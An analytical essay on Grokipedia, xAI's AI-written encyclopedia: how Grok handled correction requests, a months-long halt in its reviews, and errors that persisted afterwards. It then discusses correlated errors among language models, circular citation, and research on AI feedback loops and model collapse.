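Charlie Savage, a reporter for The New York Times, checked Grok's entry about him. It had his biography right, but the material about criticism of him was partly made up. In *Grokipedia’s Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)*, Savage (2026) describes invented articles and a distorted account of a dispute with the Washington Examiner. According to Grokipedia, the Examiner had demanded that he retract his coverage of the prosecutor John Durham. Savage knew of no such demand, and he had asked the Examiner to retract false statements about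 him.

A reader using the pseudonym Virginia Belmont offered to try to get the entry corrected. She was an experienced Wikipedia editor who had already sent Grokipedia more than 100 suggestions. *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026) prints Grok's replies. Belmont first asked Grok to read Savage's blog post, confirm that he was right and make the necessary corrections. Grok refused, saying that the request was too vague and went beyond the passage she had highlighted, and that the blog post was a self-published source from someone with an interest in the outcome.

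Savage thought this was a reasonable general policy, but he had no source to cite to show that an article didn't exist. If Grok had given the wrong date for the attack on Pearl Harbor, he could have pointed to any number of sources with the right one.

A second request got around this for one of the claims. Grokipedia said that a National Review writer had accused Savage on 4 August 2020 of selectively quoting a plea agreement in his Times article of 30 July. The agreement, by the former FBI lawyer Kevin Clinesmith, did not exist until 19 August. Belmont's new request dealt only with this claim and linked to a Justice Department press release showing the date. Grok agreed to delete the passage. It now described Savage's blog post as reliable because he was the subject of the Grokipedia article.

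Grok had good reason to treat the second request differently, since it was specific and had independent evidence. But Grok also gave opposite verdicts on the same blog post, each time because Savage had written it. Someone else with a false entry could not tell from these replies how much their own word would count. Wikipedia's editors frustrated Philip Roth by refusing to take his word about his own novel, but at least he knew he needed a published source.

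Savage then submitted requests himself and eventually persuaded Grok to fix or delete most of the false claims. Grok had invented the articles it cited, and Savage had to show that they weren't real. He would have hesitated to edit his own page on Wikipedia, because that is a conflict of interest. But another Wikipedia editor who couldn't find the cited articles could have removed the passage, since the burden of proof there falls on whoever wants to keep a claim.

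The suggestion system worked here, within days and without a lawyer. But it took a well-known journalist, an experienced editor and a lucky discrepancy between two dates. We can't infer from this case how often people with less evidence succeed.

### Five months without a decision

The Lawfare article by DiResta and Robertson describes suggestions that, in the summer of 2026, had been "in review" for more than six weeks. The two first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, so they suggested a simple addition to the entry on Musk's rocket company SpaceX. The entry didn't mention that the company had sold shares to the public for the first time on 12 June. Their suggestion got no decision. Other users had suggested the same change, some as early as the day after the sale, and were still waiting.

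DiResta and Robertson then looked for the most popular pages. Grokipedia has no public ranking, but its search box suggests the most-viewed titles for any word typed into it. They entered the 10,000 most common words in the site's page titles, which gave them more than 300,000 pages. Of these, 34,519 had at least one suggested edit, for a total of 225,496 suggestions. They found no decision dated within the previous three months. On the entry for ChatGPT, Grok had approved 12 suggestions on 24 April, the day people submitted them, but had not ruled on any submitted since. Decisions had also stopped on the entry for a second-division football club, just as they had on the biggest political entries.

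The log might have stopped recording edits while Grok kept changing the articles, so the researchers also compared about 480 pages with archived copies from before and after 24 April. The main text had not changed on any of them.

About 97% of the suggestions were tagged as updates to information, and Grok had approved or implemented 76.5% of these before the halt, so an influx of poor suggestions doesn't explain it. The halt began with Grok's automated accounts rather than the readers' queue. Those accounts had made 57.8% of all the suggestions in the sample, and they stopped in stages between March and mid-April. People went on submitting about 216 suggestions a week, and by August 13,002 were waiting.

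At 216 a week, only about 3,200 suggestions would have arrived between the halt and the article's publication. If the weekly rate and the 13,002 pending suggestions cover the same pages, most of the 13,002 were already waiting when the decisions stopped. Grok may have decided half of all cases within minutes and still left thousands of others undecided for weeks.

The log also contained errors. Each suggestion refers to a highlighted passage. xAI appears to have rewritten the whole encyclopedia on 14 March, after which the software could no longer find many of these passages. It changed past approvals to rejections, with the message "Highlighted section not found". Grok had approved ten suggestions for the entry on the actress Prunella Scales, and nine now appeared as rejected, although the new text seemed to be in the article. The 76.5% approval rate may therefore be too low, unless the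 researchers corrected for this. More seriously, a historian whose correction Grok had accepted could later find it marked as rejected.

xAI had announced nothing. The live feed that the Tow Center had used disappeared between mid-January and early March, so outsiders had lost the easiest way to see activity on the site. The most active contributors noticed the halt anyway. Just 13 people had made 42.6% of all the suggestions from humans, one of them more than 8,000. In mid-June, a frequent contributor complained that reviews had been stuck for more than 50 days. He said that someone he identified as an xAI employee had acknowledged the problem but couldn't say when it would end. An ordinary reader would have had no reason to suspect anything, because an article that nobody is correcting looks the same as one that is up to date.

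### After the restart

Grok began reviewing edits again in late September. IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site on 1 October, describes version 0.3 of Grokipedia, which had resumed accepting edits. Its home page, previously little more than a logo and a search box, now listed the latest edits, and a redesigned live-edits page could show a larger number of recent changes at once. The articles looked much the same. Silverman's "Grokipedia is back (kinda)" (2026), in *Briefing*, announced the return a day later.

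The restart repaired some prominent pages quickly. Felapton (2026), a blogger with little respect for the site, noted in a short post, *Slopopedia lurches back*, that Grokipedia now listed as dead the actor Sam Neill and others who had died since April. It also no longer described Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, as mayor of Greater Manchester. But less prominent pages still had many errors.

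Adair's article, published on 2 November, has the most detailed account of two such pages. Adair is a journalism professor at Duke University who created PolitiFact. Grokipedia has two entries that are supposedly about different people called Bill Adair. One combines the professor's career with that of a baseball player and coach who died in 2002. According to this entry, the same man managed the Chicago White Sox in 1970 and later won a Pulitzer Prize for fact-checking. The professor found too many errors in it to count.

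The other entry is about him alone, and he found 32 errors in its 5,600 words. Grok seemed to have made up seven of them, including an award from Manhattan College. Both entries had the label "fact-checked by Grok". Wikipedia's article about him is 700 words long and, by his account, has no errors.

A longer article has more room for mistakes, but Adair doesn't think Wikipedia's version is better in every way. Wikipedia's article covers trivial events in his career, neglects larger ones and leaves out criticism of his work. He thinks Grok is good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet, and that Wikipedia's overworked editors could use AI to do this. Unlike on Grokipedia, a person would then decide what went into the article.

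Adair's count shows what Grok had missed in its own articles, but not how Grok responds to reports, because he didn't describe submitting any. Since the restart, readers have again been able to see which requests Grok approves. But the three-minute median and the approval rates all predate the halt, so they don't show how fast Grok decides now or what happened to the 13,002 suggestions.

### What one owner could stop

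The first few months of Grokipedia are evidence that a model can decide on corrections faster than volunteers, on any subject and at any hour, and give written reasons for them. Some of those reasons were sensible, such as the ones for leaving a television quarrel out of a politician's biography. DiResta and Robertson, who are critical of how xAI runs the site, say that many of its articles are thorough and well structured. They think an encyclopedia written with AI could cover more people and events than Wikipedia does, particularly if humans took part.

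The halt matters more than the speed, though, because fast review helps little if the reviewer may stop for months. Suppose 200 people a day read the bridge entry, and the historian reports the wrong year. If Grok accepts her correction in three minutes, probably nobody else sees the error. If she reports it the day after the halt begins and Grok accepts it at the restart, about 31,000 more people see the error.

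Wikipedia's software breaks down too. The bot that flags retracted papers stopped for a time, but anyone could still edit the articles that cited them. Thousands of volunteers are also unlikely to stop work on the same day. Grokipedia's contributors kept working too, but they could only add to a queue. Ryan McGrady, who studies internet platforms at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told CJR that Grokipedia was "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project". He had already described it in *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again* (2025) as a step back to an older way of controlling knowledge.

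A private owner also controlled Britannica, which left some articles unrevised for half a century, but readers could see which edition they were holding. Harvey Einbinder wanted a date on every Britannica article, and xAI could similarly have added a line to each page showing when Grok had last reviewed a suggestion. Readers would then have known to look elsewhere for anything that had happened since April, though the date would not have restarted the reviews.

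A default source might not fail in the same way. The analytics firm Similarweb estimates that Grokipedia had 6.7 million visits in June 2026. Even if each visit came from a different person, that is less than half a percent of Wikipedia's estimated monthly readership. (Grokipedia's own statistics record 83 million views of its entry on Barack Obama, so those statistics may include a lot of automated traffic.) An operator whose product a billion people used would lose much more by neglecting it, and far more people would notice. But an operator that hid its decisions could stop processing reports without leaving a queue for researchers to count. DiResta and Robertson could prove the halt only because xAI had made Grokipedia's suggestions public, and operators don't publish complaints about their chatbots.

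Grokipedia's errors also reach people who never visit the site. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis by Ahrefs, a company that studies search traffic, which found roughly 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in the answers of AI systems. Most were in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, with fewer in Gemini, Copilot and AI Overviews. Wikipedia had about 25 million such citations, or 70 times as many. The count doesn't measure how many people read those answers, or how often Grokipedia was the only source for a claim. But an assistant that relied on Grokipedia's entry about Andy Burnham in the last days of the halt would have told its user that he was mayor of Greater Manchester when he was in fact prime minister.

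## What comparing independent sources adds

Anyone who read in Grokipedia in September 2026 that Andy Burnham was mayor of Greater Manchester could have caught the mistake by checking a newspaper, even without knowing anything about British politics. When two sources give different answers to a question that has only one correct answer, a reader can tell that at least one of them is wrong without knowing which.

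Disagreement between sources can signal an error, but sometimes both sources are right. One book might date the iron bridge from its opening ceremony and another from the day the first cart crossed it. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes running many models on the same tasks, treats agreement between models as weak evidence that they are right and disagreement as a strong reason to look closer. In one of its cases, the testers tried a second model only because of cost. Its answer differed from the first model's on a single item, which exposed a faulty translation the testers had already accepted.

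### How many errors a second source exposes

Suppose that two encyclopedias cover the same 10,000 facts and each gets 500 of them (5%) wrong. If their errors are independent, the second encyclopedia is also wrong on about 25 of the first one's 500 errors. It is right on the other 475, so the two disagree there. They may also disagree on some of the 25, for example by giving different wrong dates for the same bridge. Comparing the two therefore exposes at least about 95% of the first one's errors.

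If a second encyclopedia repeats half of the first one's errors, perhaps because its writers copied them, comparing the two exposes at most the other half. Readers with only one encyclopedia can't make this comparison at all.

Copying also makes the two works look more reliable than they are, because they disagree less often. The pair with copied errors disagree on only about 500 facts, compared with at least 950 for the independent pair. But when the pair with copied errors agree, they are wrong about 2.6% of the time, compared with at most 0.3% for the independent pair.

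Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula for true-or-false claims. If *p* is the error rate of the more accurate source and *s* is the share of claims that both get wrong, disagreement exposes this fraction of the better source's errors:

1 − *s*/*p*

They also show how *s* depends on the correlation between the two sources' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. For two sources that are each wrong 5% of the time, a correlation of about 0.47 is enough to hide half of the errors.

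### The jury theorem

A reader with two conflicting sources still has to find out which is right. With three or more, she could go with the majority. In his jury theorem of 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when this is a good idea for questions with two possible answers. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and they vote independently, the majority's accuracy rises as the group grows, approaching 100%. Three independent sources that are each right 95% of the time would have a correct majority 99.3% of the time.

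Sources are independent here if learning that one got a question wrong doesn't change how likely the others are to be wrong. Nine encyclopedias that all copied the same chronicle count as one source. The other condition, that each source is more likely to be right than wrong, can also fail. When most sources repeat a popular myth, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

### Whether several AI models count as several sources

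Consulting ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini protects a reader less than it would if they made their mistakes independently. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. They mainly measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. On the first leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, the models matched 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. More accurate models matched more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

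The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so the share of the first model's errors that the second repeats is lower. An appendix to the paper also includes questions that only one model got wrong. When at least one of two models from different companies was wrong, a typical pair gave the same answer about 24% of the time. If the two are equally accurate, the second model repeats roughly a third of the first one's errors, so disagreement would expose about two-thirds of them.

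Gorbett and colleagues found less protection when they had 15 open models judge whether claims were true. Disagreement exposed only about two-fifths of the better model's errors. Part of the gap comes from the task, because two models that are both wrong about a true-or-false claim always agree, whereas they could give different wrong years for a bridge. The figure also comes from the models' internal activity, not their written answers.

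Their paper includes a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answer. The tester asks each model, for example, whether 61 is smaller than 72, and separately whether it is larger. A model that says yes to both must be wrong about one, and if two models both do this, they share an error. On three sets of harder claims, 8 to 37% of the claims that both models in a pair accepted were false, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes. The double question could prove an error in 2 to 11%. It can't catch two models that give the same wrong answer without contradicting themselves.

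Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts the correlation into a number of votes. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *c*, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*)

independent judges. The models' correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2. Kohli estimates that panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. When at least one model dissented, the majority was wrong 37% of the time, so disagreement was still a useful warning.

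In a test on Colombian law, disagreement between models would have exposed most of the best model's errors, even though a majority vote was less accurate than that model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions without web access. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yet for all but five questions, at least one model was right. Gemini got 29 questions wrong, and at least one other model was right on 24 of them.

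A lawyer who asked all 15 models would therefore have had a warning about most of Gemini's errors. But the models also disagreed on 181 questions that Gemini got right. Most people would soon ignore a warning that appears on two-thirds of all questions, so weak models make poor second sources even when they make different mistakes.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers. In one set of mathematics problems, all of them got the same 5.2% of questions wrong, though that was only 17 questions. Voting could not have produced the right answers to these, but a reader might still have noticed that the models gave different wrong answers.

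Picking a second model from a different company gives limited protection against shared errors. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors were all from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the most alike. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing different families changed the rate of shared errors by less than one percentage point. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models' rough numerical estimates erred in the same direction on the same items, and models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors, but the difference was small.

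Other results probably overstate the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. But it defines an error as the gap between a forecast probability and a yes-or-no outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors by that definition, even if neither had learned anything from the other. The models tested are also old by now.

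Models most likely share errors because they learned from many of the same websites. Web search can also cause shared errors, as when both Google and ChatGPT repeated Thomas Germain's made-up story about a hot dog contest.

### How varied the claims are

Readers can notice a conflict only between claims they see, so the range of claims a source makes also matters. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models about 155 topics in 200 ways. They split the answers into about 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing. Their diversity score is the number of equally common claims that would be as varied as the actual set, so four equally common claims score 4. If one of four claims instead makes up 97% of the total and the other three 1% each, the score is about 1.2.

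Every model scored lower than a simple baseline, the text of up to 40 pages from a Google search for the topic. The search pages averaged 3,110, 18.7% more than the best model, GPT-5, which averaged 2,621. The gap may have narrowed since, because scores mostly rose from one generation of models to the next, and GPT-5 was the newest OpenAI model in the study. Giving models web pages to draw on also raised their scores considerably. But larger models were less diverse than smaller ones.

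A more varied set of claims isn't necessarily more accurate, and some of the extra claims on the web are surely false. But comparing pages exposes false claims that appear on only a few of them. Few people read 40 pages on a topic, so the variety helps mainly because different people read different pages and then talk to each other.

Wright and colleagues also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. For five of eight countries, the models' claims reflected the English article significantly more than the local one, and for none was the reverse true. This suggests that someone who asks an assistant in English about an event in Brazil or Russia may learn more from a local-language article than from a second assistant, though it doesn't show whether Wikipedia is more diverse than the models. A specialised model might also be a better second source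 than another general one. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) report in *Narrowing the Horizon* that specialised models can help preserve a broader range of perspectives on how to tackle climate change.

### Checkers that miss different errors

A second system can also check the first one's text for faults. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing text and others by deleting it, and had AI systems review the papers. The best system, a version of GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial review tool, caught 30. Together, the general-purpose models caught 91, and all the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times turned up no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

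These checkers also missed some of the same errors. If the 11 systems had missed errors independently, we would expect them to catch all 100 between them, but they all missed the same seven. Those seven were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the paper reported all of its measures. Litvak didn't measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many of the comments that weren't about the 100 errors were right.

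Even a single default source could get some of this benefit if its operator ran a second model to check it. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes measuring how unlikely one model's answer is according to a second model. Very unlikely answers are flagged as likely errors, including answers to which the first model assigns high confidence, without anyone having to know the right answer. But only the operator would see these warnings, so the public would depend on the operator to act on them.

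### One accurate source or several worse ones

A defender of the single default could reply that the old reference works weren't independent either, since one dictionary after another repeated the non-existent word "abacot". One very accurate source might also leave people with fewer errors than several poor ones. Some of the evidence above supports this, since the best single model did about as well as Kohli's panel or better, and beat the majority of the models tested on Colombian law. Kim and colleagues also warn that a diverse set of models may do no better than the best ones.

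Whether this reply succeeds depends on how many errors a source contains and how likely someone is to find the ones that remain. The table uses invented numbers for 10,000 facts and counts errors in the source a reader consults first.

| | Errors in the first source | Exposed by disagreement | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source, wrong on 0.1% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| One source, wrong on 1% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
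| Two sources, each wrong on 5%, independent | 500 | 475 | 25 |
| Two sources, each wrong on 5%, half of errors shared | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Two sources, each wrong on 1%, a third of errors shared | 100 | 67 | 33 |

The two independent but mediocre sources leave fewer hidden errors than the single source that is wrong on 1% of facts, but more than the one that is wrong on 0.1%. If the two share half of their errors, both single sources leave fewer hidden errors than the pair. In general, a single source leaves fewer hidden errors if its error rate is lower than the error rate of each source in the pair multiplied by the share of errors they have in common. If each source in the pair is wrong 5% of the time, the single source must be wrong less than 0.25% of the time to do better than an independent pair, and less than 2.5% of the time to do better than a pair that shares half its errors.

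So the defender is right about rivals that are much less accurate or copy heavily, but the last row shows that an accurate source still benefits from an equally accurate rival that shares a third of its errors. Copying among the old works was also incomplete, so a reader could find Britannica and the *Columbia Encyclopedia* disagreeing about Galileo and the Leaning Tower. Even a copy can become useful later, for example when Wikipedia corrects a date that Grokipedia copied from it and the two start to disagree.

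The table overstates the benefit of the pairs because it assumes that somebody compares the two sources on every fact. Most people don't check, so many errors that a comparison could expose will remain. But not everyone has to check, because one reader who notices a conflict and gets the error fixed protects all later readers.

The table also shows only one moment, and new errors appear as the world changes. Suppose an accurate source gains 20 errors a year, and people find 2% of its remaining errors each year because they have little to compare it with. A less accurate source gains 200 a year, but people can compare it with other sources, and they find half of its remaining errors each year. If both start with no errors, the less accurate source soon levels off at about 400, while the accurate one rises slowly towards 1,000. The accurate source takes about 25 years to pass 400, so it would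 be the better one to consult until then, although many of its errors would be decades old by that point.

A second source helps most when its information has a different origin from the first source's. Another assistant trained on the same websites adds little to a check of the iron bridge's year, while the historian's programme from the opening ceremony adds a lot because it was printed in 1897, before the web existed.

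## What happens when a model learns from people it has informed

The programme from the bridge's opening ceremony predates AI models, but later documents about the bridge may repeat a model's mistakes. Suppose a tourist asks an assistant when the bridge opened, is wrongly told 1879, and puts that year in a blog post. If an operator then trains its next model on the post, the training text contains one more page supporting 1879, and the page's only evidence is the old model's mistake.

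### Circular citation before AI

Wikipedia and the press used each other as sources long before ChatGPT. When the French film composer Maurice Jarre died on 28 March 2009, Shane Fitzgerald, a student in Dublin, added invented quotations to Jarre's Wikipedia entry to see whether journalists would copy them. CJR's *The Wikiback Effect* (2009) reprints The Guardian's correction. The newspaper's obituary had opened with one invented quotation ("My life has been one long soundtrack") and closed with another. Fitzgerald also found his words in newspapers in India, America and Australia.

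Wikipedia's volunteers were more suspicious than the journalists. They deleted the unsourced quotation twice on 30 March, the second time within six minutes, but when it was added a third time it stayed up for about 25 hours. Most of the newspapers didn't know they had printed a fake until Fitzgerald told them. If he had kept quiet, anyone could have put the quotation back into Wikipedia with The Guardian's obituary as the source, and a volunteer who checked the obituary would have found the quotation there.

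Circular citation helped keep an error in Wikipedia's article on the Casio F-91W, a cheap digital watch, for about a decade. In 2009 a wrong release year, 1991, appeared in the article, and a BBC article repeated it in 2011. Primary sources repeatedly confirmed that the right year was 1989, but the error was hard to remove because Wikipedia's editors usually treat the BBC as reliable. In 2019 KSNV, a Las Vegas television station, used the watch as an example of circular citation. That gave the editors a published source for 1989, and they restored the right year.

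The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this process "citogenesis" in 2011. People can sometimes trace it afterwards. In 2007 a Wikipedia editor wrote that people in parts of northern Canada call a group of rabbits a "fluffle". The claim was removed in 2010 and came back in 2015 with a source dated 2011. In 2023 the linguist Ben Zimmer traced the word to the 2007 edit, which he could do because Wikipedia keeps its old versions. But a chatbot's answer to one tourist leaves no public record. Someone who later found 1879 in a blog, a leaflet and a local newspaper might have no way to tell that all three writers had asked the same assistant.

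### A mathematical model of the loop

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens to a population's beliefs when an AI learns from people it has informed. It adds the AI to the statistician Morris DeGroot's 1974 model of how people learn from one another.

Suppose a town wants to know how many people cross its bridge on a typical day. Each resident counts once, which gives her a rough but unbiased estimate. Nobody counts again, but in every round of conversation, each resident replaces her estimate with a weighted average of the estimates of the people she listens to. All the estimates end up at the same number, which economists call the consensus, as long as estimates can travel from any resident to any other, directly or through others, and don't get stuck in a repeating cycle.

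The best answer the town could get from this evidence is the plain average of all the original counts. The learning gap is the distance between the consensus and that average. It appears when some people's counts influence the consensus more than others', for instance because everyone listens to the same few neighbours. In 2010 the economists Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson showed that the consensus converges on the truth as the network grows, provided influence is spread widely enough.

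Now add an AI whose current answer is *a*. Each resident updates like this:

new estimate = (1 − *β*) × (average of the people she listens to) + *β* × *a*

Here *β* is her reliance on the AI, a number between 0 and 1. The AI updates too:

new *a* = *ρ* × *a* + (1 − *ρ*) × *m*

The number *m* is a weighted average of everyone's current estimates. The training weights represent how much text each group contributes, or how much weight the operator gives that text. A lower update parameter *ρ* means faster updating. If *ρ* is 0.1, the AI keeps a tenth of its old answer each round and takes the rest from *m*. Its first answer is the weighted average of the original counts.

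The AI can only pass on other people's evidence and never counts anyone crossing the bridge, so everyone can consult it without necessarily violating Golub and Jackson's condition. But if its training gives some people's evidence more weight than others', the AI spreads that imbalance to everyone who relies on it.

### A majority twice the size of the minority

The paper's main results concern a population split into two groups. In this example, the majority is twice the size of the minority, and people are five times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. That ratio is the homophily, *h*. If the majority's counts average 2,000 crossings a day and the minority's average 1,000, the plain average of all the counts is about 1,667.

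Without an AI, the town settles on about 1,759. People in the majority give 1/11 of their attention to the minority, while people in the minority give 2/7 of theirs to the majority. The minority therefore moves further with each conversation, and the majority ends up with 22/29 of the influence (76%) instead of two-thirds, its share of the population. The learning gap is 22/29 − 2/3, or about 0.092, of the distance between the two groups' original averages.

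Suppose next that everyone has a reliance of 0.5 and that the AI's update parameter is also 0.5. Acemoglu and colleagues derive an exact formula for the consensus. Writing *g* for the ratio of the group sizes and *α* for the majority's share of the training weight, it is

[(1 − *ρ*)(*hg*² + *g*) + *αB*] / [(1 − *ρ*)(*hg*² + 2*g* + *h*) + *B*]

where *B* = *β* × [(1 + *β* − *ρ*)*h*²*g* + *hg*² + *h* + (1 − *β* + *ρ*)*g*]. With *h* = 5 and *g* = 2, *B* is 38.5, and the whole formula shrinks to

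(11 + 38.5 × *α*) / 53

If the training weights match the group sizes, *α* is 2/3 and the consensus is 0.692, or about 1,692 crossings. The gap is 0.025, so the AI has removed nearly three-quarters of the town's error. If the majority gets 90% of the weight, the consensus is 0.861, or 1,861 crossings, and the gap is 0.195, more than twice what it was without the AI.

In this town, an AI that gives the majority any weight between about 51% and 76% is better than no AI. The paper proves that such a range always exists when the operator knows exactly how the society works. It also proves that, if both groups rely on the AI equally, the AI always does harm once the majority's share exceeds *g*²/(*g*² + 1), which is 80% here. Above that share, more segregation makes the outcome steadily worse.

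Tilting the weights towards the minority isn't a safe remedy. If reliance is low enough, a tilt that puts less than half the weight on the majority helps only at moderate levels of segregation. In a well-mixed society it overcorrects, and in a very segregated one the two groups talk too little to pull the AI back.

### Why fast updating makes the AI fragile

An operator doesn't know exactly who listens to whom or who relies on its model. Training weights that match the group sizes worked well above, where both groups' reliance was 0.5. If the majority's reliance falls to 0.05 while the minority's stays at 0.5, the same weights produce a gap of 0.104, which is worse than with no AI. The minority adopts an average dominated by the majority's views, while the majority barely hears the minority's evidence.

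In this example, no single training weight for the majority would let the AI help in both extreme cases. The weight would have to be below about 54% if the majority hardly used the AI, and above about 61% if the majority relied on it almost entirely and the minority hardly at all.

The paper's central theorem generalises this. It concerns training weights that reduce the gap for every pattern of reliance and across a wide range of homophily. If the AI updates faster than a threshold speed, no range of weights, however narrow, achieves this. If it updates more slowly, some range does. This is because people's current beliefs already contain the distortions of their social network. An AI that tracks those beliefs closely feeds the distortions back, and how much they grow depends on details the operator can't see.

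According to the proof, *ρ* must be at least 0.5 to pass the test, but the actual threshold can be much higher. For a majority of two to one and homophily anywhere from 5 to 41, the paper's formulas give a threshold of about 0.98, so the AI could take only about 2% of its answer from current beliefs in each round. The threshold is this high partly because the test includes societies where one group relies on the AI for nearly everything and the other ignores it. An operator that could rule those out could use a lower *ρ*. The theorem also doesn't imply that fast updating is always harmful. At *ρ* = 0.5, the AI with matching weights was a great improvement for our original town.

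Slow updating doesn't make up for bad training weights. The table shows the learning gap in the original town, where the gap is 0.092 without an AI.

| Update parameter (*ρ*) | Weights match group sizes | 90% of weight on the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (fast) | 0.032 | 0.184 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.195 |
| 0.9 (slow) | 0.008 | 0.220 |

An AI that updates slowly keeps its first answer, which it took from the original counts before anyone had talked. Keeping that answer helps if the AI weighted the counts well, but if it weighted them badly, the town's belief ends up worse than it would with fast updating.

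### The conflict with quick repairs

Frequent retraining has a drawback as a way to fix errors quickly. If the town corrects its website, an operator that retrains every month will pick up the correction sooner than one that retrains every two years, but it will also be sooner to pick up the blog posts, leaflets and homework that its last model influenced.

The model overstates the benefits of slowness because no new evidence ever arrives, so the oldest data are always the best. In a real town the bridge might close for repairs, and a slow AI would keep reporting the old traffic. The rounds also have no fixed length, so we can't convert a threshold of 0.98 into a number of months between training runs.

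An operator might avoid part of the conflict by treating new evidence differently from repeated opinion. It could incorporate a new traffic count or an official correction at once, and wait longer before training on general web text that mentions the bridge. Acemoglu and colleagues don't test this, and the operator would need to know which pages contain new evidence. A local newspaper article, for example, might rest on a reporter's visit to the archive or on an answer from ChatGPT.

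### One AI for every topic

The paper's other main result compares a single global AI with specialised sources, such as a local newspaper or a model trained on one community's text. The comparison involves two topics, one that only the majority has evidence about and one that only the minority does. Each specialised source learns from the group that knows its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does.

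With specialised sources, people then always learn more about both topics than they would with no AI or other intermediary. If a global AI replaces those sources, people learn less about at least one of the topics. The next table applies the formulas to the same town, with an update parameter of 0.5. Each group's reliance is 0.5 on its own specialised source, 0.3 on the other group's, and 0.5 on the global AI. A gap of 1 means people learn nothing.

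| | Gap on the majority's topic | Gap on the minority's topic |
|---|---|---|
| No intermediary | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| One global AI, weights match group sizes | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Two specialised sources | 0.07 | 0.24 |

The two gaps under the global AI always add up to 1, because one group gains influence only when the other loses it. If the operator put all the training weight on the majority, the gap on the majority's topic would fall to 0.07, slightly smaller than under the specialised source, but the gap on the minority's topic would rise to 0.93.

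The result depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that people who know nothing about a topic start with a belief of zero, and everyone averages that zero in as if it were evidence. Real people can say that they don't know, or at least keep quiet. The second is that the global AI uses the same training weights for every topic. A real model may learn to rely on the town's archive for bridges and medical journals for disease, so in this respect one large model can behave like many specialised ones. The result applies best where a model can't distinguish people who know a topic from people who don't, for example when a small community has written only a few pages about its own history and outsiders have written hundreds of pages about it.

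### What the model leaves out

In DeGroot's model and in this one, nobody checks their beliefs against the facts, so the residents can't settle their argument by standing on the bridge for a day. Nobody stops relying on an AI that has been wrong before, either. The results therefore concern beliefs that people form by pooling impressions, such as how dangerous a neighbourhood is or whether a policy worked. They apply much less to the year the bridge opened, because people don't average conflicting dates, and a person or an assistant with web search can look the year up.

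The model also includes only one global AI. The paper lists several competing AIs with different training weights as a subject for future research. Until that research is done, we can't use the model to predict whether ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini together would behave more like the specialised sources or like one big AI.

### Models that train on one another's output

Experiments with real language models have begun to fill that gap, though they measure something different. If you train a model on its own output, and then train each new version on the output of the one before, quality falls. Researchers call this model collapse. Each version may lose some information, and later versions can't recover it if they see only earlier output. A fact that appears in only a few documents, like the opening date of a small bridge, is presumably among the first to go. Peterson's *AI and the Problem of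 Knowledge Collapse* (2025) is about knowledge collapse, the related worry that society as a whole will converge on a narrow and possibly inaccurate set of ideas.

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several models resist collapse better than one. They gave a small collection of Wikipedia text to one model, or divided it equally among two, four or 16 copies of that model. After training, each model wrote continuations of passages from its share. The researchers then pooled and shuffled everything the models had written, divided it equally among them again, and trained them on it. They did this ten times. After each round they measured perplexity on original Wikipedia text that the models had not trained on. A rising score meant that the models were getting worse at predicting text written by people.

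A single model did best at first because it had all the data. But its perplexity rose quickly, and the group of four had the best average over all ten rounds. The group of 16 started badly because each model had so little text, and then improved. When the researchers ran one version for 20 rounds, the best number of models kept growing. Having several models seems to help more the more often they learn from each other's output.

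Two changes made the experiment more realistic. With a larger model and more text, the single model collapsed more severely, so using several models became a bigger advantage. In another version, the researchers replaced 10% of the machine-written text in each round with original Wikipedia text. This helped, as they expected from earlier research, but the number of models still mattered more.

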